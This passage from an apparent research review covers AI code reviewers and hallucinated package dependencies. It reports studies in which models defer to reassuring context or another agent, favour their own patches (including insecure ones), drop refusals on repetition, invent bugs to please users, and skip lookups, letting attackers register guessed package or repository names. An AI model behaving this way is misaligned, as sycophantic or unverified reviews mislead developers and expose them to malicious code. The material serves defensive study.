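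The best systems in that test used GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, and newer models with better tools perform better. Yang and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, tested reviewers on 1,000 pull requests from 98 GitHub projects. In half of these, a human reviewer had caught a bug before the change was merged, and in the other half someone had found the bug after the merge. The agents could explore the repository, and nobody told them there was a bug.

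Claude Opus 5 was the best reviewer. Its five highest-ranked comments included the known bug in 79.6% of the cases where humans had caught it before merging and 64.2% of the others, for an average of 71.9%. Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, averaged 47.7%. Results on 800 pull requests from a large company's private code were as much as 25.5% lower, partly because more of those bugs required knowledge of the project to find.

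Most misses came from faulty diagnosis. Across six leading models, 95.6% of the reviews opened the file that contained the bug, but only 56.2% identified the bug.

The benchmark measures only recall. Opus 5 listed about six findings per pull request, and the researchers checked whether any of them matched a confirmed bug, but not whether the other findings were right. The pull requests date from 2015 to 2026, so people probably wrote most of the code.

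### Reviewers judging agents' code

In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026), both at Amazon, tested reviewers on code that AI agents had written. Ten models worked through series of 20 requests on Python projects, and each model decided when a request was finished. Hidden tests based on the projects' histories then showed which submissions were wrong.

For the review experiment, the researchers took 109 wrong implementations by each of ten models and paired each one with the same model's correct implementation of the same request. All ten models then judged the resulting 2,180 implementations without knowing which model had written them. They were right 53% of the time on average, compared with 50% for random guessing.

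Four Claude models, two GLM models and Kimi K3 accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations they reviewed. The three GPT models were stricter, but they rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. Each model's rejection rate for wrong code was at most 15 percentage points higher than its rejection rate for correct code.

In the opening section's illustration, a checker does net harm once its miss rate exceeds 50%. All seven lenient reviewers would exceed that rate if they missed invented packages as often as they missed these errors. But these errors were probably harder to catch than average, because the agents had already tested their work and removed the mistakes they noticed.

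Claude Opus 5 found most of the known bugs in Yang and colleagues' pull requests, but it was among the models that accepted at least 77% of the wrong implementations in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment. The scoring explains part of the difference. Yang and colleagues counted a success if any of the first five comments identified the bug, so a wrong comment lowered the score only if it pushed a correct one out of the first five. Cuadron and Gupta asked for a single verdict, so a reviewer couldn't raise its score by listing more suspicions. A person had also already spotted half of Yang and colleagues' bugs during review, which suggests that those bugs were easier to see.

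Missed errors also harmed later work. A request was about twice as likely to fail when it built on code that was already broken. When the researchers told the agent after each failed request that verification had failed, and gave it one chance to repair the code, the share of completed series rose from 51% to 59%. That message was based on the hidden tests, so it reflected information that the reviewers lacked.

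### Figma's parallel reviewers

Figma, which makes design software, reported in 2026 on AI reviewers that look for security flaws in all its pull requests. tl;dr sec's *Anthropic and Meta Agents be Hackin'*, a security newsletter, summarises how the company developed them:

1. Figma wrote a shared policy of 68 precedents to guide its agents on which risks matter.
2. Its engineers labelled false alarms by hand from eight weeks of pull requests, which raised precision from 15% to 80%.
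3. They added a second step in which an AI adjudicator reassessed the findings. This raised recall by roughly 30%.
4. They ran Claude Code and Codex in parallel because the two tools caught different bugs.

At 15% precision, developers had to read almost six false alarms for each real finding, compared with one for every four at 80%. Figma says in InfoQ's *How Figma Uses AI Agents for Security* (2026) that it improved precision first because teams can use their old bugs to measure recall but can learn little from them about how many false alarms a reviewer will raise.

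Figma tested two AI tools on 66 real vulnerabilities that human reviewers and conventional code scanners had missed. Outside researchers had reported 46 of them through HackerOne, a platform that pays for such reports, and the other 20 came from incidents and audits. Figma reports that together the tools found 50 of the 66 vulnerabilities (75.8%).

Figma observed that Claude Code and Codex catch different bugs, which is evidence that the two tools don't share all their blind spots. We can't infer this from the combined rate alone, because one tool could have found all 50.

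The amount of overlap depends on each tool's own catch rate, which tl;dr sec doesn't give. If each tool found 40 of the 66, their combined total would be about 56 with independent errors and 40 with identical errors, so a total of 50 would correspond to an error correlation of about 0.37. If each found only 33, a total of 50 would be almost exactly the expected total if their errors were independent.

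Part of the gain may also come from reviewing the code twice, whichever models do it. In tests by Yang and colleagues, a single review by GPT-5.6 Sol found 65.6% of the bugs caught before the code was merged and 49.0% of those found later. Combining three reviews by that model raised these figures to 68.0% and 53.6%. Combining reviews by three different models gave 66.8% and 52.8%, so using different models did no better than repeating one. But an agent had condensed the combined reviews into one short list and may have dropped correct findings, whereas Figma counted a bug as found if either tool reported it.

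The 75.8% catch rate is for 66 security flaws in Figma's software. The summary mentions no invented packages among them, so the figure doesn't show how often the tools catch invented dependencies. Two models can find different flaws by following different paths through the code, but this may not help if neither can tell whether a package exists. Figma also updates its policy when it discovers new bugs. If any of the 66 had already shaped the policy, the tools would do better on them than on unfamiliar bugs.

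### An invented package in a pull request

The studies in this section don't report how often reviewers catch a nonexistent or wrong dependency. The nearest evidence is the test by Erfanian and colleagues, in which even the strongest judge accepted some false imports. The judges' task was to look for errors in a piece of code, whereas a reviewer of a pull request has to notice the dependency among all the other changes.

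A new dependency may take up only one line in a large change. Yang and colleagues found that reviewers were less likely to detect bugs in larger diffs. The odds of detection were about 2.6 times as high for bugs visible in the diff itself as for other bugs. An invented package name appears in the diff, but the diff doesn't show that the package is invented, so this error is probably one of the harder ones to detect.

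If a project builds each pull request automatically, the AI reviewer doesn't need to catch an unregistered package name, because the build fails. The reviewer matters more once an attacker has registered the name. The program may then run without visible problems, and running it could execute the attacker's code. Unless the reviewer inspects the package or looks up its history, it can rely only on its memory of which packages are real.

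In a direct test, researchers would add invented packages to some ordinary pull requests and little-known real ones to others. Counting the AI reviewer's warnings in each group would give both the catch rate and the false-alarm rate. The researchers would need to repeat the test with the invented names registered, because otherwise a failed build, rather than the reviewer, could expose the invented packages.

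### Errors that reviewers introduce

A reviewer can also break correct code. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 write solutions to 116 programming problems. Each model then reviewed its own solutions and the other's. The reviewer couldn't run anything and had to return a complete program, either the original or a corrected version. A program counted as correct if it passed hidden tests.

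| Writer | Reviewer | Failing solutions fixed | Working solutions broken | Pass rate before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | 71.6% → 89.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | 71.6% → 84.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 91.4% → 91.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | 91.4% → 82.8% |

GPT-5.5's review made Claude's work worse because most of Claude's solutions already worked. GPT-5.5 repaired 30% of the failing solutions and broke 12% of the working ones. At those rates, a review helps only if more than about 29% of the solutions fail before it, and only 9% of Claude's did. A reviewer that improved an older model's code could therefore make a better model's code worse.

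The estimate is rough, since the 30% comes from only ten solutions. Some of the fixes were also unrelated to the program's logic. In one case, Claude removed formatting marks that had prevented the test software from reading GPT-5.5's answer.

In an ordinary pull request, a reviewer's suggested changes take effect only if a developer adopts them. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects and found that developers adopted 16.6% of the code changes suggested by AI reviewers, compared with 56.5% of those suggested by people. The low adoption rate limits the harm from bad AI suggestions, but it also means that good ones go unused. Adopted AI suggestions were associated with larger increases in the code's size and complexity than adopted suggestions from people. These increases aren't errors, but they can make later errors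 harder to find.

A false alarm does less damage if it comes without a proposed fix. Cuadron and Gupta told two GPT models that some of their correct submissions, chosen at random, had failed. About 98% of the unnecessary repair attempts left the code working. Rejecting one correct submission in ten reduced the share of completed projects by at most two percentage points.

None of these studies counts suggested fixes that name a bad package. A reviewer that recommends packages from memory could invent some of them, as a generator does. If it did so at the 4% rate typical of Churilov's models, 100 recommended packages would include four fakes. Developers who accepted 16.6% of the recommendations would adopt fewer than one fake on average, but a coding agent told to resolve every review comment might install all four.

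## Whether AI reviewers defer to the author or favour their own model's code

A pull request usually comes with a description and an author's name, and sometimes with the result of an earlier check. Any of these can suggest that the code is sound, and an AI reviewer trained to please people might accept the suggestion without checking it. In experiments that hold the code fixed, reassuring context makes most models flag fewer problems, though they also raise fewer false alarms. Most of the models' apparent favouritism towards code they wrote themselves has other explanations.

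### How training on approval can teach agreement

AI companies commonly finish training a chatbot with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and a separate reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer. The company then trains the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, the chatbot learns to agree with its users.

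Even a slight preference can have a large effect. Reward models usually assume that the probability of people preferring answer A to answer B is:

1 / (1 + *e*^(score of B − score of A))

If people compare two equally accurate code reviews and choose the one that agrees with the code's author 60% of the time, the agreeing review gets a score 0.41 higher. A chatbot trained only to maximise its score would produce the agreeing review every time. Companies limit this effect by penalising large departures from the original model. The result also depends on the raters, since people who test the code may prefer a review that finds a real bug.

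The early studies, by Perez and colleagues in 2022 and Sharma and colleagues in 2023, measured how much models yield to a preference the user has stated. *LLMs in Coding and their Impact on the Commercial Software Engineering Landscape* (2025) cites Sharma and colleagues as showing that training on a preference model encourages sycophantic answers. In 2025 OpenAI had to withdraw an update that had made ChatGPT too sycophantic.

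Newer studies show similar behaviour in coding. *Mitigating LLM Sycophancy in Code Smell Detection Using Evidence-Guided Reasoning Prompts* (2026) tested whether models recognise code smells, which are signs of poor design. When the prompt contained a leading opinion, models changed up to 72% of their verdicts on unchanged code. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026) found that coding agents kept editing code that was already sound and dropped their refusals when the request was repeated. GPT-5.4 removed as many as 13 of its own earlier additions from a single codebase.

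### Telling the reviewer that the code is safe

In *When AI Agrees Too Much*, Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026) tested whether models reviewing code for security show something similar to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. They gave six models 497 files from real projects, 247 with a known vulnerability and 250 repaired versions. Each model judged every file with a neutral prompt and with prompts that suggested an answer. The strongest reassuring prompt stated that the file didn't contain the type of vulnerability in question.

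| Model | Vulnerable files flagged: neutral → told safe | Repaired files flagged: neutral → told safe |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.2% → 3.6% | 96.8% → 2.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4% → 8.5% | 68.4% → 5.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8% → 53.8% | 95.2% → 49.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.4% → 75.5% | 95.7% → 54.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5% → 79.4% | 92.8% → 66.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7% → 88.8% | 88.0% → 71.2% |

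The fall in detection was statistically significant for every model except Opus 4.5. A weaker suggestion that the code was secure lowered detection by 54 percentage points for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 23 for GPT-4o-mini, but by less than two points for the other four.

With the neutral prompt, however, the models flagged almost as many repaired files as vulnerable ones, so a flag was weak evidence that a file contained the known vulnerability. The reassuring prompt made Claude Sonnet 4.5 miss more vulnerabilities, but it also made the remaining warnings more informative, as the gap between its flag rates for vulnerable and repaired files grew from about 2 percentage points to 21.

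Alexopoulos and colleagues also read the models' explanations for their correct flags. With the neutral prompt, 46% to 71% of these explanations, depending on the model, described a problem unrelated to the known vulnerability, so the table overstates how many real discoveries the reassurance suppressed. GPT-4o-mini still flagged nine vulnerable files when given the reassurance, and it explained eight of them correctly.

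### Authors, task wording and earlier verdicts

Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, varied other parts of the context. Eight models judged 435 vulnerable C and C++ samples and 435 harmless counterparts. The researchers changed one of three things:

- **The author.** The prompt attributed the code to either a principal security engineer or a newly hired junior developer.
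- **The stakes.** It mentioned either the delays that false alarms cause or the damage from a missed vulnerability.
- **An earlier verdict.** It reported that an automated analysis had marked the code either safe or vulnerable.

The table shows each model's vulnerability detection rate with the alarming version minus its rate with the reassuring version, in percentage points. A negative number means the model detected more vulnerabilities with the reassuring version.

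| Model | Author | Stakes | Earlier verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.7 (not significant) | +13.6 | +28.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | −4.4 | +21.5 | −9.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +3.8 | +19.9 | +4.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | +16.9 | +19.8 | +25.4 |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | +21.6 | +25.5 | +27.7 |
| Llama 3.3 | +17.6 | +35.0 | +40.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +12.6 | +36.3 | +9.2 |
| Mistral Small 3 | +23.5 | +29.7 | −9.4 |

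False-alarm rates changed by almost the same amounts as detection rates. An earlier verdict of "vulnerable" rather than "safe" raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's detection rate by 28 points and its false-alarm rate by 32. Shahriar and colleagues conclude that the context changes how readily a model flags code, not how well it tells good code from bad.

The stated author affected the open models' results most. For most of these models, detection was 7 to 17 points lower than with a neutral prompt when the code was attributed to a security engineer, and at most 7 points higher when it was attributed to a junior. They seem to have deferred to the expert more than they gave the junior's code extra scrutiny. Claude's net change was near zero, but it missed 12 vulnerabilities only when the expert was the stated author and 15 only when the junior was. GPT-5.2 found more vulnerabilities in code attributed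 to the expert, which simple deference to authority can't explain.

It's debatable whether any of this counts as sycophancy. Shahriar and colleagues excluded sycophancy because it requires a user to state a belief, which they consider unusual in automated review. A model may also use an earlier verdict simply as evidence, which wouldn't be sycophancy. Both their study and the one by Alexopoulos and colleagues tested only finished models, so the results can't show whether training on approval caused the effect.

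Authorship also influences human reviewers. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (2026), 447 software engineers each reviewed the same four pieces of code, with randomly assigned labels for the author's seniority and use of AI. The seniority label biased their ratings of both the code and the author's competence, while the AI label biased neither. An earlier study at a large technology company found a penalty for using AI, but only among reviewers who hadn't adopted AI themselves.

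### False assurances from another tool

A reviewer may also receive another tool's findings, which resembles one checker passing its endorsement to the next. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested how models respond when those findings are wrong. They built a program that analyses C and C++ functions and writes notes about them, for example that the code checks a value before using it. They gave models the same functions with true notes, a false assurance that a missing check existed, or a false alarm that an existing check was missing. The whole study covered 916 pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions, 11 model configurations and 16,572 audits.

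True notes barely improved accuracy. Compared with true notes about the same operations, false assurances lowered vulnerability detection by 11 points for one DeepSeek model and by 13 to 19 points for four of seven other models. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy, and the models disputed them much more often than false assurances.

This asymmetry is hard to explain by a general change in willingness to flag code, because that would move verdicts by similar amounts in both directions. Liu and Gao suggest that a false alarm prompts the model to look for the supposedly missing check, which it finds, while a false assurance gives it no reason to look. That would be a failure to verify, and it need not involve a tendency to agree.

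Such assurances could weaken a chain of package checkers. In the earlier example, two independent checkers that each missed 25% of the fakes let 2.5 out of 40 through. If seeing the first checker's approval cuts the second's detection rate by 19 percentage points, the second misses 44% of the fakes it receives, and 4.4 out of 40 get through both. Nobody has measured this effect for package names, so the 19 points are only a guide.

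### Favouring one's own work

A model may prefer its own code because that code is better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) separated this legitimate preference from a harmful one by using tasks with checkable answers, including programming problems. Models that wrote better code were also better judges of code. But when a large model's own program was wrong and another model's was right, the large model still preferred its own in roughly 50% to 75% of cases.

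That figure mixes two problems. The model may favour its own work, or it may miss an error that it would also make. If it couldn't solve the task itself, it may be unable to recognise the right solution, whoever wrote it.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, used a control to tell these apart. They took cases in which a judge's own answer was wrong and replaced it with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge's preference came from recognising its own work, it should have weakened. The measure is therefore:

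excess preference = P(votes for its own wrong answer) − P(votes for another model's wrong answer)

Llama 3.3 70B gave its own failing programs a 38.7% chance of winning against correct ones. That was 9 points more than the 29.7% it gave other models' failing programs, which served as the control. Across 37,448 comparisons on all kinds of task, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control.

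The remaining excess in the programming results is small, but it was statistically significant for seven of the 11 models, all of which are now old. I calculate that it averaged 4.4 points across the 11, out of an original 32.7. The highest was 10.3 points, for Qwen2.5 72B.

A reviewer's preference for a coding style can also look like favouritism. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), Claude Haiku chose its own programs over DeepSeek's 75.2% of the time without being told who wrote them. Gemini and DeepSeek, judging the same pairs, also chose Claude's programs about 64% of the time, which leaves about 11 points unexplained. Much of this came from a preference for documented code. When only one program included a description of what it did, Claude chose that program 84% of the time. After the researchers made the style uniform, no significant self-preference remained. DeepSeek, whose own code is terse,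 preferred the other model's program in every pairing.

In these experiments, a model chooses between programs, but a reviewer usually judges a single change. In that case, where the code appears in the conversation matters. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate the same code patches both in a new conversation, as something the user had supplied, and in the model's own earlier reply.

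Models rated patches as more correct and less risky when the patches appeared as the models' own replies. The probability that GPT-5 rated a randomly chosen working patch of its own above a failing one was 0.99 in a new conversation, 0.92 when it rated the patch in a later turn, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in the same reply. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, this probability stayed at 0.99 even if the prompt presented them as Claude's own earlier reply.

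A model's bias towards its own code is strongest when it rates what it has just written. In one test, this bias made the model five times as likely to approve an insecure patch. Telling the model who wrote the patch had little effect. Ratings typically differed by less than half a point out of ten when the prompt named the model itself or another model as the author.

*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) offers another partial explanation. Models often failed to correct errors in their own output but corrected the same errors when a user presented them. The rate of this blind spot averaged 64.5%. The researchers link it to training data with few examples of writers correcting their own mistakes. Adding a word such as "But" or "However" after the error made models more likely to correct it, so they evidently had some of the knowledge they needed.

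Some evidence also suggests that models are not generally reluctant to correct their own work. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) tested models from four families by offering them edits to written answers that broke an instruction. A program had confirmed that the edits were improvements. Models that had written the answers treated the edits no differently from models that had never seen the answers being written. However, accepting a good correction may be easier than finding the error unaided, and the test didn't involve code.

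### When one agent gives way to another

Some systems have two agents argue about a review before a developer sees it. *Adversarial Review* (2026) tested one such system, in which a reviewer and a critic exchange comments. In one case, the reviewer approved a change that contained a real bug. It answered the critic with a weak argument that cited no code, and the final review no longer mentioned the bug.

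In another case, the critic agreed with all of the reviewer's tentative concerns and added a speculative one. An AI judge then marked three of the five resulting comments as fabricated. So agents that agree with each other can drop a correct objection or confirm a false one.

The researchers scored the reviews with F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The exchange scored 0.457, while the other three methods scored about 0.50. After the researchers changed the prompts to address both failures, the exchange scored 0.533, the highest of the four. They seem to have developed the changes on the same benchmark, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere.

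*Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026) cites related findings from question answering. Simulated agreement among other agents more easily misled an agent that was initially right than corrected one that was initially wrong. In another study, a misleading cue shared by a panel of safety checkers led its majority vote to flag every harmless item.

Reviewers can also object to sound code without another agent's influence. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) describes models that reject correct programs when comparing them with written requirements, and finds that more detailed prompts can make this worse. Agreeableness could contribute to this failure too, because a request to find bugs implies that there are some, and a model trying to please the user may invent one.

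### What reduces deference

Telling a model to be more critical is the easiest remedy, but the evidence that it works is weak. Liu and Gao's best instruction, to treat assurances as claims to verify, raised accuracy by 18 points on the first set of functions but failed on new ones. Shahriar and colleagues also found that standard defensive prompts, such as an instruction to ignore everything except the code, didn't keep detection from falling.

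Asking a model to reconsider its verdicts can add false alarms. In an early trial by Liu and Gao, a DeepSeek model correctly judged both the vulnerable and the repaired version of a function in 10 of 30 pairs. After receiving notes and a request to reconsider, it got 9 pairs right. Five of the seven verdicts it changed were on repaired functions, which it now called vulnerable.

Having models reason more before giving a verdict has produced mixed results. Chen and colleagues found that it reduced harmful self-preference. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the test with their control, the benefit was inconsistent, and Qwen models often became more biased. Khullar and colleagues also found no consistent benefit.

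Alexopoulos and colleagues report that removing the description and other information about a pull request restored detection in every affected case. This works because the reviewer no longer sees the author's reassurances about the code. But the description may also explain what the code is supposed to do, and without it a reviewer may miss a departure from the requirements.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* gives a rough idea of how much seeing the original requirements affects an AI reviewer. The author planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and documentation that Claude Opus 4.6 had apparently written. Withholding the original requirements raised F1 by 2.2 and 3.0 points for two Gemini reviewers and lowered it by 0.2 for GPT-5.4. The author didn't test whether these small differences could be due to chance.

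Liu and Gao had a model verify each note against the code in a separate request, then showed it which notes had failed before it gave a verdict. When the notes gave false assurances, this raised accuracy by 12 points on 300 new pairs. It did not lower accuracy when the notes were true. The gain for a second model was half as large and not statistically significant.

Khullar and colleagues' results favour moving the code to a new conversation, where GPT-5's ratings separated good patches from bad ones almost perfectly. The benefit was smaller for planted errors. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) reported an F1 of 28.6% for a review in a new session and 21.7% for a second review in the original session. But a single review in the original session scored 27.1% after the author excluded a run of doubtful origin, which wasn't significantly different from the new session's score. Most of the 6.9-point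 gap therefore came from reviewing twice in the same session.

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, one review by Claude in a new session and one by a different model together found 56.7% of the planted errors, while two reviews by Claude in new sessions found 42.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come from that model's ability rather than its independence. The study has one author and hasn't been peer reviewed.

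A model that didn't write the code can still be worse at reviewing it than the model that wrote it, as GPT-5.5 was with Claude's programs in the tests by Xiang and colleagues.

These remedies would help least with an invented package. In Liu and Gao's tests, a reviewer could refute a false assurance by reading the function. If a pull request calls `statement-tables` a popular library, hiding that claim removes the endorsement, but the code still doesn't show whether the package is genuine. A fresh conversation doesn't supply that information, and a different model may not know either.

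## Checkers that can look a package up

A registry lookup shows whether anyone has published a package under a given name, which a model working from memory can only guess. Software that looks up every name will catch every hallucinated name that nobody has registered. But in tests, coding agents that could search the web often answered without searching. A lookup also misses the only hallucinated names that can do harm, which are the ones an attacker has already registered.

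### How an existence check works

Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui (2026), in *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code*, describe an existence check for Python code. Their detector works roughly like this:

1. It lists the modules that the code imports.
2. It removes the modules that come with Python, such as `os` and `json`, because they aren't on PyPI.
3. It asks PyPI about each remaining name. Where a module and its package have different names, it also tries the package's name.
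4. It flags every name for which PyPI returns a "not found" response.

Mistakes in the second and third steps cause false alarms. Djire and colleagues found that treating Python's built-in modules as hallucinated packages raised the measured hallucination rate by up to 9.4 percentage points. In the ordinary coding tasks that Hillah and colleagues tested, the only names missing from PyPI were `dateutil` and `cv2`. Both are correct module names, provided by the packages `python-dateutil` and `opencv-python`.

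After that correction, 1,134 code samples from six models contained no hallucinated packages. Churilov's models invented at least one package in 2% to 3% of their answers, a rate that would have produced roughly 30 faulty samples here. The prompts probably explain much of the difference, because these tasks mostly called for well-known libraries. When the same six models answered 100 prompts that named obscure or invented libraries, 244 of the 600 samples (41%) contained a hallucinated package.

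A lookup can also fail without showing whether the package exists, for example when the registry is overloaded. Churilov treated timeouts and server errors as unknown results. A developer's tool can do the same, retrying the lookup and delaying the installation until it gets a clear answer. If the tool treats a timeout as a pass, a fake package can get through when the registry is slow.

An existence check can easily get a perfect score in a study. Hillah and colleagues' simplest detector found every hallucinated package with no false alarms, but they point out that this was inevitable, because they had used the same lookup to decide which packages were hallucinated. The score doesn't measure how well the check would protect a developer from an attacker.

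### Agents that can search but don't

A model with access to a search tool may not use it. Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beware of Agentic Botnets* by asking coding agents to clone, or copy, GitHub repositories given only the project's name. The full address also includes the name of the account that owns the project, so the agent had to find the owner or guess.

A wrong guess creates the same risk as a hallucinated package. If no account has the guessed name, an attacker can register it and put a malicious repository at the address the agent is likely to use.

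One experiment used Cursor CLI, the command-line version of the Cursor coding agent, with three models, five recent projects and nine wordings of the request. In 1,381 of the 1,500 runs, the agent produced an address that the researchers could check:

| | Correct address | Wrong address |
|---|---|---|
| Agent searched the web | 877 (93.4%) | 62 (6.6%) |
| Agent did not search | 4 (0.9%) | 438 (99.1%) |

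The agent skipped the search in 32% of these runs, and those runs produced 438 of the 500 wrong addresses. If it had searched every time and still been wrong in 6.6% of cases, it would have given about 91 wrong addresses.

This estimate is rough because the agent decided when to search, so the runs with and without a search differed in other ways too. Still, the agent was wrong 99% of the time when it didn't search, so searching could hardly have made it less accurate.

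How often the agent searched depended on the model. In a test on ten recent projects, four Gemini and GPT models searched in 59% to 99% of runs and gave wrong addresses in 1.5% to 8%. Claude Opus 4.5 searched in 73% and gave no wrong address in 155 usable runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched in only 31%, and it gave the right address in all of those runs and none of the others.

The wording of the request also affected how often each model searched, but not in the same way. When the user wrote "clone" and the project's name, Gemini 3 Flash searched in 99% of runs and Sonnet 4.5 in 21%. When the user asked the agent to print a command to clone the project, Gemini's rate fell to 2% and Sonnet's rose to 49%. A developer therefore can't rely on one phrasing to make every model search.

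Sycophancy is unlikely to explain these differences, because neither request contains an opinion or a false address for the model to agree with. The agent apparently treated some requests as tasks it could do from memory, and which ones depended on the wording in ways a user would not expect.

Searching didn't always help. For a project called `antigravity-manager`, the agent was wrong in about half of the runs with every model, even when the user phrased the request as a question. The researchers attribute this to other projects having the same name, which a search can't resolve unless the user says which project she wants.

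Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, searched in only about 15% of 500 runs and never found a correct address without searching. Spira and colleagues conclude that the choice of agent is critical. But their comparison doesn't isolate the agent's effect, because Gemini CLI ran Gemini 2.5 Flash while Cursor ran the newer Gemini 3 Flash.

The percentages may not carry over to packages. The projects in these tests were mostly new, so the models had probably seen little or nothing about them in training, while an agent asked for a PDF reader has many familiar packages to choose from. The result about skipped searches applies more broadly. If a check matters, the software around the model should run it every time instead of letting the model decide.

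### Trend Micro's comparison of models and agents

Park, in *Slopsquatting*, a 2025 report for the security company Trend Micro, compared three kinds of AI coding system on Python web-development tasks:

- eleven plain models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini;
- two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, which can search or test code as they work;
- the Cursor editor with three added tools, for reading current documentation, planning and searching the web.

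An AI agent wrote 100 tasks, each required to combine at least four specialised areas and use several libraries less than a year old. The plain models invented no packages in most of their answers, but two to four on some tasks. According to Park, the coding agents cut the rate of invented packages "by roughly half", and Cursor with its added tools had the lowest rate. Park gives no exact percentages for these comparisons.

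The plain models did all 100 tasks, but the agents and Cursor, which Park ran by hand, did only the ten on which the plain models had hallucinated most. This selection could exaggerate the benefit of the agents. Models' results vary from run to run, so some of the ten tasks were probably chosen partly because the plain models happened to do worse than usual on them. The plain models would probably have invented fewer packages on a second try too. A fairer comparison would have given those tasks to all the systems in a new round.

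Many of the invented names also came from the tasks. One task called for "the latest PyWebSocketX" and the "VulcanMind inference library". Claude Code listed both as dependencies, and Park found neither on PyPI. The report prints five such examples, with 11 missing packages in total. At least eight of those packages match libraries named in the task.

The experiment therefore contains a chain of AI errors that Park doesn't discuss. One AI system apparently made up libraries while writing the tasks, and other AI systems then wrote code that depended on them. Even Cursor, which could search the web, did this. The examples resemble the requests for nonexistent packages in *Refusing the Impossible*, except that these agents had tools they could have used to discover the problem.

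Park writes that Cursor validated each dependency against a live index. But none of the three added tools was specifically a PyPI lookup, and finding a name on the web doesn't show that it is on PyPI. In one task, Cursor listed `serverless-python-requirements` as a Python package. It is an npm plugin, and Park attributes the error to Cursor reusing the name without verifying that it was on PyPI.

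An agent can also find out whether a package exists by trying to install it. A web application that OpenAI's Deep Research agent wrote for Park crashed, and the agent recommended installing `starlette-reverse-proxy` to fix it. The installation failed because PyPI had no such package. Checking this way is dangerous because, if the package does exist, installing it downloads whatever somebody has uploaded under that name. Park recommends using an isolated environment to install packages that an AI system suggests, so that malicious code can do less damage.

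### Retrieval and other defences

Some defences are meant to stop the generator from inventing packages. Djire and colleagues compared seven such defences on the eight small open models and four programming languages described earlier. For each language, the models answered 1,000 ordinary requests for package recommendations and 1,000 requests to install an invented package.

The table gives the share of recommended packages that did not exist, averaged over the 32 combinations of model and language.

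| Defence | How it works | Ordinary requests | Requests with an invented name | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | The model picks words partly at random | 29.7% | 73.2% | None |
| Retrieval | A search adds five registry packages to the prompt | 18.1% | 59.3% | A search index, which an attacker could poison |
| Self-refinement | The model criticises and revises its answer | 25.6% | 59.9% | Up to five more rounds |
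| Greedy decoding | The model always picks the most probable word | 25.6% | 74.7% | Fewer suggestions |
| Nudging | A second model supplies words when the first is unsure | 26.5% | 73.8% | A second model; more syntax errors |
| Contrastive decoding | The model favours words that a stronger model rates much higher than a weaker one | 29.8% | 74.8% | More computation; more syntax errors |
| Active layer-contrastive decoding (ALCD) | As DoLa, but only where the model is unsure | 33.8% | 81.1% | More syntax errors |
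| DoLa | The model favours words that gain probability between its early and late layers | 38.0% | 84.9% | More syntax errors |

Retrieval was the only defence that brought in facts from outside the models, and it helped most on ordinary requests. It lowered the average rate from 22.2% to 11.5% for Python, from 35.1% to 11.7% for Ruby and from 38.2% to 13.3% for Rust. But it raised the rate for JavaScript from 23.4% to 36.1%, and seven of the eight models did worse with it. The researchers don't establish why, but they recommend carefully validating the npm search index and its settings before relying on them.

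Retrieval may also have been easier here than it would be in practice. GPT-4o-mini wrote the ordinary requests from registry descriptions of popular packages, so their wording probably resembled the entries the search had to find. A developer describing a problem in her own words might get less relevant results.

When the request contained an invented name, retrieval helped much less. It cut Gemma 4B's rate on Python from 77.2% to 11.4%, the best result in this test, but on Rust it raised the average rate from 57.1% to 63.3%. Retrieval only adds suggestions to the prompt, so the model can ignore them and use the name the user supplied.

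Self-refinement did about as well as retrieval on these requests, though it uses no outside facts. The five methods that only change how a model picks words barely helped or made the results worse.

A model with a low hallucination rate can still have other problems. With nudging, 29% of the Rust programs that one DeepSeek model produced had syntax errors. Contrastive decoding reduced the number of both real and fake packages in the models' code. The researchers measured how useful the recommended packages were by comparing them with packages that had similar descriptions. Greedy decoding did best on this measure, so it offered the best balance for a team that can't add retrieval.

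Spracklen and colleagues had tested retrieval and fine-tuning earlier. According to Djire and colleagues' summary, retrieval substantially reduced hallucinations and largely preserved code quality. Fine-tuning, which trains the model further on examples of valid package recommendations, also produced strong reductions. But it needs training data and computing power, and developers have to repeat it for each new model. A fine-tuned model also still relies on its training data, which doesn't include packages published later.

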